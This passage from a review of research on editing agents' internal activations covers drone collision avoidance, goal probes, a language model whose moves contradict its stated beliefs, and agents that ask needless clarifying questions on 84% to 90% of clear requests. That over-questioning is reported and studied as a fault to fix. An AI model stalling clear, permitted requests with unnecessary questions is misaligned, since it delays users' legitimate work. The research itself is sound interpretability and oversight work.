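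The second set of probes can predict the agent's goal accurately even if the agent doesn't store one, because what it sees and carries often makes the best next step obvious. The agent may still store a goal, since its policy could work one out from the observation and then represent it. The failed edits are better evidence that it doesn't, though they cover only the goals and probe directions that the researchers tried.

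Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies. The researchers think this strengthened learned reflexes for particular tasks, since they found no single stored goal that they could redirect to something new.

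The 2022 proposal gives the agent only information and doesn't change its reward, so this failure isn't direct evidence against it. But the failure suggests an easy check for any probe, which is to train another probe on the raw observations. If that probe is just as accurate, high accuracy on the embedding is weak evidence about what the policy has computed.

### Collision avoidance in flying robots

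Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, tried to reduce collisions among eight simulated quadrotors, small drones with four rotors each, in a room full of obstacles. Each drone runs its own copy of a frozen policy. It receives the drone's own motion and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbors, and its distance from nearby obstacles. One hidden layer joins this information into an embedding of 30 numbers:

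z = [own state, neighbors, obstacles]

A small classifier takes the embedding z at every step and predicts whether the drone is heading for a collision. To train it, the researchers labeled an embedding "unsafe" if a collision followed within 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds at the 100 steps per second they later used on real drones. Embeddings that the classifier classifies as safe pass through unchanged.

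After three unsafe readings in a row, a second network computes an edit. This network is recurrent and was trained only on flights that led to collisions. It uses the last few embeddings to predict what z would be 10 steps later if the drone kept heading for a crash. The neighbor and obstacle parts of this prediction then replace the same parts of the current embedding.

The policy therefore responds as if the danger were a tenth of a second closer, so the drone turns away earlier. The edit changes a belief about the world but deliberately exaggerates the danger, whereas a person in the 2022 proposal reports the truth.

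For the main test, the researchers collected 2,600 set-ups in which the unedited policy had at least one collision. The edits cut the total number of collisions from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 flights had none. The share of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose much less, from 58% to 64%. Collisions remained in only 16% of flights, so even if every drone in those flights had crashed, about 20% of all drones must have avoided collisions but missed their goals. Many of those drones may have missed their goals under the unedited policy too.

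Choosing only set-ups with collisions makes any disturbance look better than it is. A random edit could avoid a crash by luck if it sent a drone on a different path, and the researchers didn't test random edits. One of their weaker methods gives a rough idea of how much luck could contribute. It compressed unsafe embeddings into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a standard technique, and then rebuilt them. This removed all collisions from 19% of the flights, compared with 84% for the main method. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 2,600 set-ups, so the result on new ones might be slightly worse. The improvement persisted when they added random noise to the simulation and averaged over ten runs.

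This method helps when the policy has detected an obstacle but responds too late. It can't replace a person's report when a sensor misses the obstacle, because the classifier reads the policy's embedding, which would contain no sign of the danger.

### Why the drone's own motion has to stay accurate

The result depended heavily on which part of the embedding the edit replaced:

| Part replaced | Collisions | Flights without collisions |
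|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 |
| Neighbors and obstacles | 583 | 2,175 |
| Everything | 67,951 | 128 |

Replacing everything caused 12 times as many collisions as leaving the policy alone, probably because the prediction also describes the drone's own motion a tenth of a second ahead. The policy then sets the rotors for a speed and tilt the drone doesn't have yet, which makes the drone unstable. Editing a later layer, where the network has already mixed the three kinds of information, did even more damage.

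The size of the exaggeration also mattered. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 caused 60,547 collisions, even though the edit still did not change the drone's own state. Das and colleagues attribute such failures to predictions that depart from the policy's normal activations, which is also the danger of over-editing with a probe.

The classifier and the second network together have fewer than 10,000 weights and add less than a millisecond per step, so they fit on the microcontroller of a small real drone. In demonstrations with one drone and with four, the edited policy avoided obstacles that the unedited one hit. The paper shows example flights but doesn't report collision rates from repeated trials.

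### Teaching the same drones new tasks

A follow-up, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), edits the same kind of policy at every step, so it needs no classifier to decide when to edit. The drones had three new tasks to do while they flew to their goals: following a set speed profile, keeping a square formation in groups of four, and staying out of view of surveillance cameras.

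They first trained a sparse autoencoder to split the embedding into separate features. For each task, they selected the features that correlated most strongly with relevant measurements, such as a drone's velocity. Then they trained a small steering policy by reinforcement learning to choose two numbers for each selected feature ℓ, a multiplier m and an offset c:

ℓ' = m·ℓ + c

The autoencoder turns the edited features back into an embedding, and the rest of the frozen policy runs on it. The steering policy trains on a reward for the new task, with penalties for crashes. It learns by trial and error which edits lead to good flights, so nobody has to specify a target value for any feature.

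The researchers compared these edits with a linear-probe method adapted from Buurmeijer and colleagues, which calculates each edit from a formula. Each task used 1,000 set-ups. In the last three columns, the first number measures the task error or camera exposure, so lower is better, and the percentage is the share of flights without collisions:

| Task and measure | No edit | Linear-probe edit | Learned edit |
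|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error (meters per second) | 0.322, 99.0% | 0.294, 99.0% | 0.085, 98.7% |
| Formation error (relative to the target distances) | 0.280, 99.5% | 0.315, 95.8% | 0.086, 98.5% |
| Camera sightings per flight | 3,597, 99.1% | not tested | 1,151, 96.5% |

The learned edits barely changed how often the drones reached their goals without colliding. The rate went from 88.8% to 89.9% in the speed task, from 99.7% to 99.4% in the formation task and from 92.4% to 91.2% in the camera task.

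The linear-probe edits made the formations worse. Das and colleagues say only that such methods struggle with a task that depends on teammates. Another possibility is that an edit can set a belief to the desired outcome without causing the policy to bring it about. If a drone's embedding represents the group as already in formation, the drone may have nothing to correct. The edits in the 2025 study avoided this problem because they exaggerated danger, which the policy had already learned to move away from.

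Both the multiplier and the offset were necessary. With offsets alone, the formation error was almost as low, at 0.096, but only 76.4% of flights were free of collisions. Letting the steering policy edit all 30 activations directly, without the autoencoder, raised the error to 0.797. The study didn't test random edits, but replacing the embedding with the autoencoder's reconstruction, without steering, barely changed performance, so the improvement came from the learned edits, not the autoencoder.

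The learned edits probably change information about a drone's own motion, because the researchers selected features for the speed task by their correlation with velocity. This qualifies the 2025 finding that replacing motion information with a prediction is dangerous, since a steering policy can apparently learn limited changes to that information that keep the drone stable.

The camera task is the most relevant to the 2022 proposal, because the original policy never encountered cameras in training and has no input for them. The steering policy receives the camera information and turns it into changes in features that the original policy has. The original policy therefore doesn't have to represent the property already, but engineers need a simulator, a reward and a new round of training for each task.

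### One edit and twelve later steps

A drone's policy gets a new edit at every step, but a recurrent network might need only one if it carries the change forward. The physics network that Liu and Chen studied can carry forward a change in one object's velocity, as an earlier section's comparison with true observations showed. That edit came from measured changes in the hidden state, not from a probe, and a program specified the new velocity.

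Of the edits the researchers tried, the smallest that passed used four directions. In a linear approximation of the network, less than 3% of the edit's effect remained in those directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the other activations. The four directions are a convenient place to make the change, but the network doesn't store velocity there.

Directions fitted at the seventh timestep also worked at the two steps before and after it in two of the three networks. A formula fitted only on changes to horizontal or vertical velocity could also change both at once, with about 90% of those edits succeeding in the typical network.

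Two features of the set-up probably made the task easier. The networks had trained on trajectories with sudden velocity changes like those the edits produced, so they had learned how to continue from them. They also received no new observations during the 12 steps. An agent with a broken sensor keeps receiving wrong observations, which could soon overwrite a correct edit.

The failed edits to an object's position still passed a simple accuracy test. After a small shift in position, the researchers checked whether the network's predictions were close enough to the new trajectory. Networks with a random edit or no edit also passed, so the shifts were evidently too small for this test to detect whether an edit had worked. Liu and Chen also cite Zhang (2026), in which shifts derived from probes changed the predictions of two networks that simulate games, so a probe can supply this kind of edit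 too.

### Beliefs and actions in a language-model agent

A person can usually tell a language-model agent a fact directly, so an edit would be useful only if the agent ignores what it has been told or already knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases with gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model received a text map of a small grid and had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

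To measure how often this kind of mismatch occurs, the researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it usually made. The belief-action gap for a move a is the value it gives up:

gap = max over a' of E[V(a')] − E[V(a)]

V(a) is the value of the situation after move a, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by the model's estimated belief. Suppose this belief puts 80% probability on a state where going up is worth 1 and going left 0, and 20% on a state where the values are reversed. Going up is then worth 0.8 on average and going left 0.2, so going left has a gap of 0.6.

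The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the beliefs that the probes recovered became less certain. These are rough estimates because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

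Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves. They worked with the activations at the last 12 tokens (pieces of text) of its reasoning. A non-linear readout could predict from these activations how decisive the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A prediction based only on length reached 0.64. The interventions had very different effects:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
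| Adding a direction associated with a move | chose that move in 3.6% of cases |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | chose the intended move in 3.6% of cases |
| Swapping in a few directions from another case | never produced the intended move |
| Swapping in all the activations at the 12 tokens | produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases |
| Adding a sentence that recommends the second-choice move | produced that move in 62.5% to 100% of cases |

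The sentence worked least often when the model was at least 95% confident in another move. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

The failed steering direction isn't a direct test of the 2022 proposal, because it was meant to change a move rather than a belief. Also, the readout predicted how decisive the model is, but the edit was meant to change whether it goes left or right. A readout of decisiveness doesn't show which activations control that choice.

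Even replacing everything at the 12 tokens had a limited effect, probably because most of the written reasoning was still there. The model typically wrote about 1,500 tokens per decision and usually settled on a move about halfway through. Its later computation can draw on all the earlier text, which still supports the original move. This is similar to an agent holding several copies of a property, but here the copies are spread over hundreds of tokens. An added sentence works differently because the model can interpret it in light of everything else it has written.

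Using text to change a model's behavior doesn't always work either. When researchers gave the model reasoning from a different situation and told it to disregard that reasoning, it made the intended move in only 1% of cases.

### Agents that ask needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a case in which an edit succeeds where an instruction fails. A user asks a language-model agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although only one is addressed to Sam. Four of the five model families in the study asked unnecessary questions like this for 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for 36%.

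Despite the title, a rule-based program intervened in the experiments instead of a person. It marked each needless question as a mistake, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators who judged a sample of the same exchanges.

The researchers trained one linear probe on whether the agent was about to ask and another on whether the request was ambiguous. They then edited the embedding just before the agent answered, moving it only along a probe's direction. For the first probe, they tried two targets:

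smaller edit: the average position when the agent acts

larger edit: that average plus its distance from the average when the agent asks

The table gives the share of needless questions that each edit turned into actions:

| Model | Smaller edit | Larger edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% |

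Random directions had no effect at the same layers. But the researchers tested them only with the recipe for the smaller edit, which barely moves an embedding along a random direction because both averages are almost the same there. The control therefore shows that the editing procedure itself is harmless, but not that a random push of the same length would also fail.

These edits changed a behavior, but edits to the agents' belief about whether a request was clear, which are closer to the 2022 proposal, did almost nothing. Moving the embedding towards "the request is clear" stopped at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Moving it towards "ambiguous" on requests that the agents had handled directly produced no questions in 13 attempts with Qwen and one in 12 with Gemma.

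The first failure is easy to explain, because the probe showed that these models already represented the request as clear, so there was no false belief to correct. The second suggests that they don't use this belief when deciding whether to ask, though the samples are small. The researchers ran both belief tests only on Qwen and Gemma. Phi-4 would have been a better test, because its embedding was much closer to "ambiguous" when it asked than when it acted, so its questions may have come from real uncertainty.

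The belief probe was still useful for deciding when to edit. In another test on Qwen, the program edited the behavior only if one probe indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the agent was about to ask a question. This cut failures by 74% to 83% in three runs of 200 new tasks. Adding "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the agent's instructions made the overseer intervene more often in all three runs.

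The gain came with a small drawback, as the agent acted without asking on two to four more of every hundred ambiguous requests. Acting on a misunderstood request can be worse than asking a needless question. Someone could also write a request that makes the belief probe give a wrong reading, causing the agent to act when it shouldn't.

The best direction for the edit also varied between models. On Gemma, the researchers compared the behavior probe's direction with one they got by instructing the model to always ask or never ask. Although the probe was accurate, its direction turned only nine of 76 questions into actions at the smaller model size, while the other direction turned all 76.

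To make the change permanent, the researchers also trained some of the models' weights on the program's corrections. Limiting the training to the layers around the successful edit worked well on Qwen in all three runs. On Gemma, the model trained this way never asked for clarification, even when a request was ambiguous. Engineers therefore can't infer which weights to retrain from where an edit works.

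### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether an edit works depends more on whether the agent needs the edited information for its next output than on how accurate the probe is. Othello-GPT can't predict legal moves without the board state, and a drone can't avoid obstacles without their positions. The probes for Craftax goals and for ambiguous requests were accurate, but edits along their directions failed. The question-asking agents could ignore whether a request was clear, because asking had become their usual response.

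The successful methods also differ in how closely their directions were tied to behavior:

| Source of the edit | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for a belief | Othello board | ambiguity of a request |
| Probe for a goal or behavior | needless questions | Craftax goals, drone formations |
| Predicted or measured change in the embedding | drone collisions, velocity of an object | position of an object |
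| Training on the outcome of the edits | all three new drone tasks | full edits without an autoencoder |

Some edits that used probes worked and others failed, so a probe can find a useful direction but won't always. Methods that learned from the embeddings of real trajectories or from the results of their own edits had the best record on robots and physics, where engineers could generate thousands of examples in a simulator.

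The effect of an edit also depends on how much of the agent's information it can reach. The drone policy passes everything through 30 activations, and the physics network carries its whole state in 192, so an edit there can reach all the information that later layers receive. In the language model, an edit to the last 12 tokens left hundreds of earlier tokens unchanged and still available to the model.

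Replacing the whole embedding with one from a suitable other case gives a first estimate of what a smaller edit could achieve. Full replacement worked in the physics network before the researchers tried four directions, but it redirected only 20.8% of moves in the grid. A smaller edit can exceed this estimate because it can go beyond the values that normally occur. In tests on needless questions, moving Qwen's embedding to the average for acting changed 20% of cases, and moving it twice as far changed 97%. Doubling the distance could do harm in a drone, where an otherwise successful edit led to tens of thousands of collisions when it looked 30 steps ahead instead of 10.
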